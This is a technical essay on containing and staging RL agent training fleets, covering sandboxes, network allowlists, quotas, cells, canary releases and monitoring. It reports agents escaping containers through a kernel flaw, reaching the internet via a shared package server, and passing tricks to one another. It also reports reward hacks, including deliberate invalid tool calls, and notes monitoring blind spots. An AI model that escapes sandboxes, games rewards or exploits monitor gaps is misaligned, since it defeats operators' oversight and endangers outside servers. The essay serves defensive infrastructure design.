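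**Recordings** are the safest substitute, because no request leaves the cluster. Kar and colleagues record all the traffic in a browsing session and play it back with the network shut off. Details such as timestamps change on every visit, so a new request may not match the recorded one. Their software works out which details vary and ignores them. The team kept 15,600 recorded environments in which an agent could still finish its task. *MTA-Agent* (2026) similarly stores earlier results of web searches, page reads and image searches and returns them during training.

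An agent that tries something nobody recorded gets no useful response, which is a real handicap in reinforcement learning because it depends on exploration. Recordings also work poorly for tasks that change the site, since the right response depends on what the agent did before. For search, a fixed snapshot of the web avoids the first problem because it can answer new queries. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a snapshot and used live search only in testing.

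**Replicas** can handle changes an agent makes. Apple had coding agents write about 2,800 small websites that remember what a visitor has entered during a session. Besides being safe, these sites cut the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to 50–150 milliseconds, which made training 30 to 40% faster overall.

The agent may learn the behavior of the replica instead of that of the real service. Roboticists call the difference the sim-to-real gap, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that builders of language-model agents should borrow robotics methods for dealing with it. An operator can at least measure the gap. *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 real exchanges with the workplace software Lark, half of them failures, put its simulated tools into the state the real ones had been in, and compared the replies. A simpler simulator tended to return generic error messages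 where the real server gave a specific code.

**Dry runs** suit the final step of a task. The service checks a request and reports what it would have done, but doesn't carry it out. An agent that has to place an order and then move the delivery date therefore can't do the second step, because there is no order to change. Verma uses dry runs for the last evaluation before release.

Errors are probably the most important thing for a replica to include. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on tool-use tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance taken from documented failures. Misspelled or reworded text lowered accuracy by less than 5%, runtime errors such as timeouts and refused logins by roughly 30%, and misleading tool descriptions by roughly 40%. The runtime test made every first call fail, so runtime errors would lower accuracy less in ordinary use. Training a small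 model on disturbed examples closed about 27% of the gap for runtime errors, even though the examples contained no runtime errors.

Errors also matter for safety, because OpenAI's agents tended to start probing when tools were missing or broken. An agent trained in a replica where every tool works gets no practice in stopping when one fails. An operator can break the replica's tools on purpose and reward the agent for reporting the fault, which is much safer than finding out how the agent responds on a real network.

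### What one kernel crash costs

Even with good replicas, the agent's own commands have to run somewhere, and the main options are three types of sandbox. A container uses few resources and starts quickly, but it shares a kernel with other containers on the same host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, and it needs more memory and takes longer to start than a container. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, such as Android, and uses the most resources.

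Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. If all 3,200 containers share a kernel, a crash like the one caused by the agent's text search ends all 3,200 rollouts. If each rollout has its own microVM or full virtual machine, the same crash ends only one. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a crash ends only the rollouts in one of them. If four of these virtual machines split the 3,200 containers evenly, a crash would end 800 rollouts.

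If one sandbox in a million crashes its kernel, a DeepSeek unit would have three crashes a day. With 3,200 containers sharing each kernel, those crashes would destroy up to 9,600 rollouts, or about 0.3% of the day's total, compared with three rollouts if each sandbox were a microVM with its own kernel.

Crashes alone don't justify buying the extra machines that microVMs would need to save 0.3% of the work. At 800 microVMs each, 160 machines hold 128,000 sandboxes, far below the unit's peak of 380,000, which would take 475 machines. These densities are loads that DeepSeek has run successfully, not hard limits. On one sampled machine, the day's peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, which suggests that switching to microVMs may require closer to double the machines than quadruple.

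The better argument for microVMs is that an agent might take over the kernel instead of crashing it. The agent would then control every container on the machine and could use whatever the machine can reach. This happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take full control of the machine. DeepSeek recommends microVMs for security tasks and containers for ordinary programming, which seems sensible as long as agents on ordinary tasks don't start behaving like attackers.

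Amazon uses containers throughout, and its agents' code runs in them with administrator rights. Yan and colleagues explain that microVMs would need either dedicated physical machines or nested virtual machines. gVisor, which puts a layer of software between the container and the kernel, only partly supports the filter that blocks outgoing traffic. They explicitly do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

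### Credentials, allowlists and quotas

Giving each rollout its own credential, instead of a shared one, lets the operator cancel it without stopping the rest of the fleet and see in the logs which rollout used it. At Amazon, every command sent to a sandbox must carry that sandbox's own token, a rule the team introduced because an unrelated program had been able to run commands. DeepSeek gives separate accounts to the agents that build training environments and the agents that later work in them, and it clears out leftover data, so that the builders' answers don't leak. These measures don't help against a token that an agent finds on the internet, so the operator also has to control where the agent can send it.

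A network allowlist permits connections only to listed destinations. DeepSeek gives each sandbox its own filter, which checks the address, port and protocol of each connection. DeepSeek can also change the list during a task. An operator could allow package downloads during sandbox setup, then close the network before the agent's first action.

The agent must not be able to edit the filter, even with administrator rights inside the sandbox. Amazon meets this requirement by having a separate, more privileged container install the rules before the agent's container starts. Creating a sandbox takes 3.7 seconds with Amazon's network guards and 2.2 seconds without them, a small delay for a rollout that lasts many minutes. But a request for somebody's finished solution may go to the same package proxy as a request for a needed package, and an allowlist of addresses can't block one without blocking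 the other.

Quotas limit actions that the operator permits but does not want repeated too often, such as sending a message or opening an account. DeepSeek's quotas cover computing resources and work as a hierarchy. A project can pass part of its allowance to a subproject, but never more than it has, and the same holds when an agent creates the subproject. This structure would also suit consequential actions, because a limit on each rollout does not cap the total for the job. If each rollout may send one email, a job with 32,000 rollouts could send 32,000 emails.

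If the whole fleet may take at most *Q* such actions an hour and detection takes *d* hours, then at most *Q* × *d* harmful actions happen before anyone knows. A quota of 20 an hour and a delay of three hours allow at most 60. This limit holds however many agents misbehave, and the operator doesn't need to predict why.

The quota also has to hold when the software that enforces it fails. Amazon has an optional shared pool that limits how many sandboxes exist and how quickly new ones start. If the pool returns an error, a worker usually creates a sandbox directly, even when the error means that the pool is full. In one experiment, 4.3% of gradings bypassed the limit this way. This fallback is reasonable for keeping training moving, but it would be wrong for a limit on irreversible actions.

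### How a package server undid OpenAI's isolation

Even if each of OpenAI's containers had worked perfectly, the package server would still have connected the fleet to the internet and its rollouts to each other. The server could fetch material from outside, and its shared credential let rollouts from separate training and evaluation runs leave files for each other without exploiting any flaw.

When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed routes it knew about, and restricted the requests agents could make. Two days later, agents reached the internet again through flaws OpenAI had not known about. The credential had made the server easier to abuse, but agents did not need it, because the server could still make outside requests on their behalf.

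A more durable design would separate fetching packages from serving them. A process that agents cannot contact would fetch approved packages, and agents would see only a read-only copy on a machine with no route to the outside. The drawback is that agents couldn't get unapproved packages they need, and OpenAI's agents started searching for a way out in May because resources were missing. Somebody would have to check beforehand that each task's packages are on the approved list. Amazon already does a similar check for grading. Before the agent sees a task, a known-good fix has to pass and an empty one has to fail.

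OpenAI's response on 20 July was less targeted. It blocked all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes at first, required every workload to use a microVM, and cut off access to the package server, which it later removed from the sandbox system.

### Cells and shuffle sharding

Another remedy is to give each part of the fleet its own package mirror. In a true cell, a group of rollouts also has its own credentials and network gateway, so agents that take over the mirror gain nothing in the next cell.

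Running several copies of a service doesn't by itself create cells. DeepSeek keeps multiple package mirrors behind one shared address, and if a mirror fails, the network redirects its traffic within seconds. This protects well against an outage, but any rollout may reach any mirror, so the mirrors don't divide the fleet into cells. DeepSeek gets closer to cells by keeping different users' sandboxes apart, which limits the spread of kernel faults and sudden surges in demand but means fewer sandboxes fit on each machine.

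Amazon uses a subtler method, shuffle sharding, which the Amazon Builders' Library's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains with eight servers. Apply it to eight package mirrors. The ordinary way to divide them is into four fixed pairs, with a quarter of the training runs assigned to each pair. If one run overloads both its mirrors, every other run on that pair loses its packages. With shuffle sharding, each run gets two mirrors chosen at random from all eight, which allows

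(8 × 7) / 2 = 28

different pairs. Two runs share both mirrors only one time in 28.

Suppose that 280 other runs are in progress when one run disables both its mirrors. With fixed pairs, about 70 of them lose access to their packages, compared with about 10 under shuffle sharding. Under shuffle sharding, another 120 or so share one mirror with the faulty run and can continue with the other if their software retries there, and about 150 are unaffected. The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. Amazon's Route 53 service, which directs internet traffic to the right servers, assigns each customer four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

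All this assumes the danger is an outage. If the danger is that agents leave messages or tampered packages on a mirror, one shared mirror is enough for one run to affect another. Two runs have a 46% chance (13 in 28) of sharing at least one mirror, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. Retrying doesn't help either, because a tampered mirror still responds to requests.

With shuffle sharding, a message can spread to more mirrors over time. A run that can write to mirrors 1 and 4 can copy a message from one to the other, and a second run that uses mirrors 4 and 7 can carry it further. Seven runs with the right pairs are enough to connect all eight mirrors, and a fleet with hundreds of runs would almost certainly connect them. With fixed pairs, a message never leaves the pair where it started. Shuffle sharding therefore suits mirrors that agents can only read, while anything they can write to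 belongs in a separate cell.

A team can partly protect against tampering by requesting sandbox images by digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, instead of by name. Amazon did this in its production runs to keep its training and grading images identical, but the practice also guards against a swap like the one in OpenAI's cache, because a substituted image would have a different fingerprint.

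### Two network barriers

OpenAI's longer-term redesign assumes that an agent will compromise some part of the system. It runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Outgoing traffic can reach only approved destinations. High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access beyond a cached service for specific needs. Other research can fetch live pages case by case. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

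The value of a second barrier depends on whether it fails separately from the first. If each one is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are faulty together once in 10,000 cases. But suppose that one time in 500 a single mistake, such as an error in a settings file that both rely on, disables them both. The chance of an open path is then about

0.002 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0021,

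or one in 476, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. Improving either barrier on its own would barely change the result.

The six Amazon sandboxes reached the internet despite their label because the rule that should have blocked their traffic was missing and they had no second layer of protection. Amazon's software now applies the label only if it also installs the rule, but this change doesn't add a second layer.

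OpenAI's own incident shows a different weakness, which is that extra barriers don't stop an agent that can misuse a service they all allow. On 9 July an agent broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls, the second barrier, blocked that attempt, but the agent then went through the package server, which those controls allowed. OpenAI's promise to isolate, restrict or replace supporting services in its redesign therefore probably matters more than the second network layer. Its report explains the design but gives no results from an attack on it, though the company says it will regularly test the design with its own models.

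### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Failures in ordinary cloud services can show how well this kind of isolation holds. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 in Northern Virginia, one of the regions that make up its cloud. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. One component planned which addresses to use, and three others, in separate data-centre zones, each applied the plan independently. One of the three fell far behind and overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another was deleting outdated plans at the time, and it deleted the old plan, which was now active. This left the database's name with no addresses. None of the three could repair it, so engineers had to fix it manually.

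The three components were redundant, but they all worked on the same record. Running them independently protected against the loss of a zone, but not against a bad interaction through that record. OpenAI's setup, in which separate containers shared a package server, was fairly similar, although at Amazon nobody was looking for the weak point.

The failure then spread to other services through their dependencies. Amazon could not start new virtual machines, because the system that manages them used DynamoDB. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to fail because new machines came into service before their network settings were ready. Customers had trouble with functions, containers, logins and call centres. Engineers restored the DNS record after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Counting only the services that used DynamoDB directly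 would have badly underestimated the disruption.

The regional boundary held in important respects. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of step with Northern Virginia. But Redshift, a service for analysing data, used a login function in Northern Virginia to look up users' groups, so some customers in every region could not run queries. AWS calls this a defect. An inventory should list this kind of dependency, which AWS had missed despite its long experience of isolating failures.

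The customer support system moved to another region as planned, and it was built to keep running if a service holding account details did not respond. That service responded with invalid answers, and the support system locked out legitimate customers. Replicas and mirrors can have the same limit. A second package mirror can keep a rollout going when the first is down, but it does not protect the rollout if the first serves tampered packages.

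During the outage, faulty health checks led Amazon's load balancers to take working servers out of service. As one of its remedies, AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit works even if the checks are wrong again for a new reason.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage. However, the system that manages them holds a short-term lease on each physical server, and as those leases ran out, Amazon could no longer process changes such as a shutdown until it had renewed them. That works well for websites, because customers want their machines to keep running. In a fleet of agents, it could leave thousands of rollouts still acting while the usual way of stopping them is out of order. A fleet could instead require each sandbox to renew its permission to use the network every few minutes and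 cut it off when renewal fails. The drawback is that renewals can pile up after an outage, as they did at Amazon. When the database came back, so many leases needed renewing at once that they expired again before the system could finish.

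## Releasing new weights, tasks and tools to a small part of the fleet first

Quotas, cells and network barriers limit the damage from one failure. Releasing each change to a small part of the fleet first also limits how many rollouts encounter a new fault. During training, the learner produces new weights many times a day, and engineers keep adding tasks, tools and monitors. Changes are the usual source of trouble in ordinary services, and Google traces most of its incidents to releases of new software or settings.

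### Google's canary procedure, applied to training

A canary should test a single change. Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once, since their effects can mix. This is difficult in training, because the weights keep changing while the operator tests, say, a new tool. The operator can solve this by giving both parts of the fleet the same weights at every moment, so that the tool is the only difference between them.

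The operator then picks the rollouts that get the change. These rollouts should resemble the whole fleet, and the more requests vary, the larger the sample needs to be. Agent tasks vary enormously, so drawing the canary at random is safer than starting with easy tasks. A canary limited to tasks that some model had already solved would have left out 93% of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board.

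A canary has to run for at least as long as one unit of work takes, which Google illustrates with jobs such as video encoding. At DeepSeek, the longest-lived one per cent of sandboxes last more than three hours, so a one-hour canary would end before those rollouts finish. Long rollouts matter for safety because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The time of day also matters because some faults appear only under heavy load. For example, a package server that is slow at peak hours may cause the same kind of missing tools that led OpenAI's agents to start probing.

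The unchanged part of the fleet, the control, should run at the same time as the canary. An operator who replaces every copy's weights at once can only compare the fleet before and after the change, which is risky because much else changes with time. If the weights are updated in the middle of a rollout, as DeepSeek does, that rollout belongs in neither group, so canary rollouts need to keep one version to the end.

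Comparing a canary with its control can be misleading if the two share infrastructure. Google warns that a bad canary may also harm the control through a common database or network, which keeps the difference between them small. OpenAI's package server could have had this effect, since an agent in a canary could have left a working trick there for agents in the control. A canary of anything risky therefore needs its own cell.

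The learner creates another link between the two groups, which a web service doesn't have. If 1% of the fleet tries a new task that rewards a cheat, the learner may reinforce the cheat in the weights that the whole fleet uses next. The operator can prevent this by withholding the canary's trajectories from the learner until the canary has passed. Some will be too old to use by then, but this loses at most 1% of the data.

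Choosing what to measure is harder. Google recommends ranking the possible metrics by how clearly they indicate a real problem and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Reward cannot be the safety metric, because cheating can increase it, and a checkpoint that cheats more often may look like an improvement. Reward can mislead even about ability. Verma reports a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Better safety metrics are connections blocked by the network filter, use of credentials the operator never issued, writes to shared services, and kernel crashes. These should come from logs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them.

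Finally, a person or a program has to decide whether the release should continue. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. A release tool sets up the canary and requests an evaluation. The service compares the canary group with the control group, using at least five minutes of data, and returns a pass or a fail. It never changes the production system, and it gives no confidence score, so users can't apply their own thresholds to one.

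Some of the service's design would be dangerous in a rollout fleet. It checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether either group is healthy. If the old weights already break into servers, new weights that do so equally often will pass. The service also learns what is typical for each system. As Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge, an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually cause the service to treat its behavior as normal. An operator should therefore add fixed limits, such as a ban on using stolen credentials in either group. The service can also return no verdict when its data is unavailable, and the operator should treat that as a failure.

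### Weights, tasks, tools and monitors

| Change | What the canary runs | What it is compared with | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | A random sample of tasks on the new checkpoint | The same tasks on the previous checkpoint and on a fixed older one | More probing, or more serious kinds |
| New task environments | The new tasks, with trajectories withheld from the learner | Established tasks of the same type | Tasks with no honest solution; passes by odd routes |
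| New tools or permissions | Tasks with the tool switched on | The same tasks with it switched off | Uses the designers did not intend |
| New monitors | The new monitor on live trajectories | The old monitor on the same trajectories | Missed harm and false alarms |

Engineers can put a new tool behind a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes shipping a feature switched off, turning it on for 1 to 10% of users, and turning it off immediately if something goes wrong. An operator could build a new tool into every sandbox image but leave it off, with the switch outside the sandbox where the agent can't reach it. The operator could then withdraw the tool without rebuilding thousands of sandboxes.

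Traffic teeing, in which engineers send a copy of each request to a new system and discard its answers, works well for testing monitors. Google cautions that the copied requests can have side effects, for example through a shared cache. A monitor that only reads trajectories largely avoids this problem, so it can run on the whole fleet from the start. Once it can stop rollouts or lower their reward, it changes what the agents learn and needs a canary release.

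### How much a clean canary proves

Suppose each rollout has the same small probability *p* of doing something harmful, independently of the others. The chance that *n* rollouts are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean canary leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

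If the canary, the small part of the fleet that gets a change first, completes n rollouts and none are harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful rollouts is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, at least one harmful rollout would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Bounding the rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts. In a fleet that runs 3 million rollouts a day, a 1% canary runs 30,000 a day and needs ten days to reach that number.

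The next table gives the chance that such a canary contains at least one harmful rollout, and the number of harmful rollouts per day if the whole fleet received the change.

| True harmful rate | Chance in 5 hours | Chance in 1 day | Chance in 10 days | Harmful rollouts a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 300 |
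| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 26% | 95% | 30 |
| 1 in a million | 0.6% | 3% | 26% | 3 |

A one-day canary is very good at revealing frequent failures, but it usually misses a failure that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts. After release to the whole fleet, that failure would happen 30 times a day.

These figures are optimistic. If all eight rollouts in a group behave alike, 300,000 rollouts are equivalent to 37,500 independent trials. The bound is then one in 12,500, and reaching one in 100,000 would take 80 days. If the monitor catches only half of harmful rollouts, that time doubles. A rollout also counts as clean only after enough time has passed for someone to notice any harm, so an operator with a long detection delay can't use the most recent data.

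The weights don't stay still for ten days, either. A learner that updates every half hour produces 480 versions in that time. If version *i* runs *n*ᵢ rollouts at harmful rate *p*ᵢ, the chance of a clean canary is about

exp(−(*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …)).

A clean result therefore puts an upper bound of about 3 on the sum in the inner brackets, and so an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the average rate over the ten days. The last day's weights alone produced 30,000 rollouts, which gives a bound of one in 10,000. The newest version produced only 625, which gives a much weaker bound of one in 208.

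An operator can't run a long canary on every update. Freezing the weights for ten days would keep the evidence current, but it would also stop training. Keeping 99% of the fleet on old weights while 1% tries the new ones isn't much better, because trajectories from the old weights soon become too stale for the learner. A clean record from earlier weights should probably count for something, since consecutive versions are nearly identical, but it can become outdated quickly. OpenAI saw out-of-bounds probing increase during a single run, and a trick left on a message board can change what agents do overnight without any change in the weights.

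The operator can get answers sooner by counting more common warning signs. Suppose 1% of rollouts in the control attempt a connection that the filter blocks. If the new weights are no worse, the operator would expect 30 such rollouts, give or take five or six, in 3,000 canary rollouts, which take about two and a half hours. If 60 turn up, the new weights are very likely worse. If the rollouts in each group of eight behave alike, the usual variation is nearer 15, and 60 is suspicious but less conclusive. But nobody knows how many blocked connections correspond to one serious break-in, or whether that ratio stays the same as the model improves.

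### Staging by permissions

Showing that the rate of harmful rollouts is below *p* takes 3/*p* rollouts. If the true rate is exactly *p*, an average of three of those will be harmful. A larger canary finishes the test sooner but causes the same expected harm. This is acceptable when the harm is a failed web request. In Google's model, damage is proportional to the traffic exposed to a defect, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. An operator who wants no break-ins at all can't establish that there will be none by exposing strangers' servers to 300,000 or more rollouts.

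The alternative is to give the new weights to the whole fleet but restrict what the rollouts can reach. With no outside connections and only replicas of tools, the fleet completes 300,000 rollouts in 2.4 hours, and any harmful ones damage only replicas. The learner also gets fresh trajectories from every rollout, so training doesn't have to wait.

The drawback is that agents may not behave the same way in a replica. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, says the model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get more reward. This behaviour would make sealed tests overstate the danger, which is the safer error. But tests could also understate it, because an agent could just as well hold back in a test, and a replica won't include flaws in the real service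 that its builders don't know about. Limits on permissions therefore work best when combined with limits on share, so that each new permission goes to a small part of the fleet first.

The ladder below combines them. Its thresholds are judgments for a fleet that runs 3 million rollouts a day. An operator with a smaller fleet would need longer at each stage.

| Stage | What rollouts can reach | Enter when | Advance when | Return to stage 1 if |
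|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed | Replicas and recordings | A test from inside the sandbox fails to reach the internet; each task has a known honest solution that passes | 300,000 rollouts finish with no serious violation, even against a replica | Any traffic leaves the cell |
| 2. Internal services | A read-only package mirror in a separate cell | Stage 1 has been clean for the past day | 1% of the fleet, then 10%, each runs for a day with no more blocked connections than the control | Anyone finds a write to the mirror, or a request it passed on |
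| 3. Live reading | Approved sites, through a gateway that refuses writes | A named person can shut the gateway at any hour | 1%, then 10%, each runs for a day within the same limits | An agent writes to a site or uses a credential it was not given |
| 4. Reversible writes | Test accounts the operator owns, under a fleet-wide quota | The operator has practised undoing each kind of write | There is no higher stage during training | Any outsider is affected |

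Tasks, tools and permissions go through these stages once, and again if somebody changes them. New weights need a faster route because there are so many versions. The operator can permanently keep 10% of the fleet in stage 1, running the current weights on a full mix of tasks, which provides 300,000 sealed rollouts a day. Each new version keeps the previous version's permissions as long as the past day's sealed rollouts are clean, so no clearance depends on old evidence alone. The bound still describes an average over the day, so a sudden change in the last hour could go undetected.

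Google has found that engineers will sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, so low-risk changes need a shorter process. By 2008 about 30% of its launch reviews fell into a low-risk class with an almost trivial checklist. A typical launch in this class added no new server program and raised traffic by less than 10%. In training, a batch of mathematics problems that use no tools might qualify. A new package source should never qualify, even if adding it changes only one line in a settings file.

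Under these rules, OpenAI's fleet would have failed stage 2 early and gone back to sealed sandboxes, because an agent first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, 36 days before agents reached the internet through it. But the shared credential allowed such writes, so they would have looked like ordinary traffic unless somebody had decided in advance that agents should never make them.

### Cursor's training on live users

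Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has gone furthest in publicly describing reinforcement learning on live work, but it did not start with live work. Cursor's *Composer*, the launch account of its first agent model, describes training on software problems in large codebases with the same search and editing tools the product uses. According to AI Engineer's notes on a talk Cursor gave in 2025, the company released early prototypes under the name Cheetah. Users liked the speed but did not find the model capable enough for daily work. Cursor then built a benchmark from its own code and development work, and aimed to produce a checkpoint that its developers would choose every day.

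*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a later model in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. Live training supplements this kind of simulated training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor first used live training on Tab, its code-completion model, and then on Composer.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users. A cycle takes five hours, so users can receive several new checkpoints in a day. Cursor also ran A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, and used them to improve Composer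 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Cursor releases checkpoints quickly to keep the weights that generate the data close to the weights that the learner is about to change, because training works best when they are the same. But a canary version has to stay in use long enough to produce evidence. The earlier example took ten days, in which Cursor could release 48 checkpoints. To bound a harmful rate below one in 100,000 in the five hours between releases, with the canary running on 1% of sessions, Cursor would need 30 million sessions in total during those five hours.

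The gate Jackson and colleagues describe mainly checks that the model has not become worse at its job. They don't mention testing for harmful actions or releasing each checkpoint to a small group first. Unlike most rollout fleets, Cursor has the safeguard of a person who directs the agent and usually responds within an hour. The company expects this safeguard to weaken as agents take on longer background tasks and return to the user only every few hours.

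Two reward hacks appeared during Cursor's live training. In one, the agent exploited the fact that Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. When it was likely to fail a task, it learned to make an invalid call on purpose to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A canary can have the same flaw if the operator leaves out rollouts that crash or lose their logs, because those may be the worst ones.

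In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, and the agent learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward made the agent stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

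A canary that compares each checkpoint only with the one before could easily miss a gradual decline. Suppose each new version makes 0.5% fewer edits than the last, a drop too small to fail the comparison. After 48 versions, the editing rate has fallen by 21% (0.995⁴⁸ ≈ 0.79), even though every canary passed. The canary for new weights therefore also needs to compare each checkpoint with a fixed older one.

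Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because real users complain when the agent doesn't do its job. That seems right for these two hacks, which waste users' time. User complaints would not help catch an agent that pleased its user by taking a password from somebody else's server. The user would have working code, and the person harmed would not be a Cursor customer who could send feedback.

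### CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for intruders. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

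CrowdStrike staged only some of its releases. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new program code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, a second kind of update, contained only settings for what suspicious behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike checked these updates with an automatic validator and then released them without stages, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

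The fault had been in the code since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because every rule used in testing, including those in the 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had the wildcard and worked without trouble.

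One of two new rules released in July had a real condition in the 21st field. The validator passed it because the validator was also written for a program that supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the program tried to read past the end of a list of 20. Because the program was running inside the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for the rest. In an alert that CyberProof reproduced, CrowdStrike acknowledged that some machines kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file. Microsoft's *KB5042421* reports that repeated restarts worked for some customers. Otherwise someone had to start each machine in safe mode and delete the bad file, often after entering a recovery key for the encrypted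 disk. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* adds that the outage itself kept some organizations from getting their keys. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online.

A canary would almost certainly have helped. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of these machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, even if the company had still taken 78 minutes to respond. The failure was frequent, nearly immediate and easy to see, since a crashed machine stops reporting. Few harmful agent actions are as easy to catch. An agent may misuse a stranger's credential only once in a million rollouts, and its sandbox keeps running normally when it does.

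The outage is more useful as a guide to which changes an operator should stage. CrowdStrike released its code carefully but let settings through quickly because it did not count them as code. A training team could easily do the same by reviewing a new version of the sandbox software at length but not reviewing a task file, a scoring script or an extra address on the network allowlist. Any of these can, within minutes, change what thousands of agents do. Changes to monitors should be staged too, since CrowdStrike's bad update was itself meant to collect information about new kinds of attack.

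CrowdStrike's trust in its earlier releases also shows that the 3/*n* bound covers only the conditions already tried. If as many machines ran the spring rules as later crashed, the bound on the crash rate would have been about one in 2.8 million. That bound didn't apply to a rule with a real condition in the 21st field, because no earlier rule had one. In the same way, a million clean rollouts on tasks where every tool works are poor evidence about what agents do when a tool is missing. A canary needs to include the conditions likely to cause trouble, even if the operator has to create them.

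CrowdStrike now releases this content to progressively larger groups of machines, starting with a canary group and pausing at each stage to collect data. Customers can set separate schedules for test machines and critical ones, or hold a particular version. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) also describes software that detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the machine into safe mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a requirement that security companies in Microsoft's partner programme release updates gradually and monitor them, and a new way to send repairs to Windows machines that can't start.

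Staging slows down urgent fixes, which was CrowdStrike's reason for skipping it. A training operator faces the same pressure when it discovers that agents are using a new route to the internet. Closing the route across the whole fleet at once is usually right, because the worst likely result is a lot of failed rollouts. But losing the connection can prompt thousands of agents to look for another way out, so it is safer to pause the affected tasks at the same time.

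## Watching the fleet and deciding when to stop it

Canaries miss rare failures, so some will show up only after a change has reached every rollout. The operator then has to notice the failure quickly and be able to stop the agents. Stopping them was the harder part at OpenAI in 2026. People at the company saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but agents still broke into Hugging Face.

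### Why training curves don't help

Engineers who run reinforcement learning already watch graphs all day, mostly of average reward. These graphs are nearly useless for catching a rare harmful act. Take the earlier batch of 8,192 rollouts and suppose a quarter of them pass. If one agent turns a failure into a pass by breaking into a server, the average reward rises by 1/8,192, or about 0.00012. The ordinary variation between batches is about

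√(0.25 × 0.75 / 8,192) ≈ 0.0048,

which is some 40 times larger. The break-in also moves the curve upwards, which engineers take as good news.

Reward also arrives only after a rollout ends. OpenAI noticed the rise in rewarded probing only in its review after the break-in. A graph of misbehaviour can also mislead, since plotting only the total rate of unauthorized communication would have hidden the rise in the serious kind. At Alibaba, the first warning came from the firewall.

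### Logs, sensors and decoys

Each of the other available signals has its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections to odd addresses, scans of other machines, large transfers | Requests that a permitted service passes on |
| Identity logs | New administrators, unusual requests for login tokens | Misuse of a login that everyone shares; strangers' credentials used on strangers' systems |
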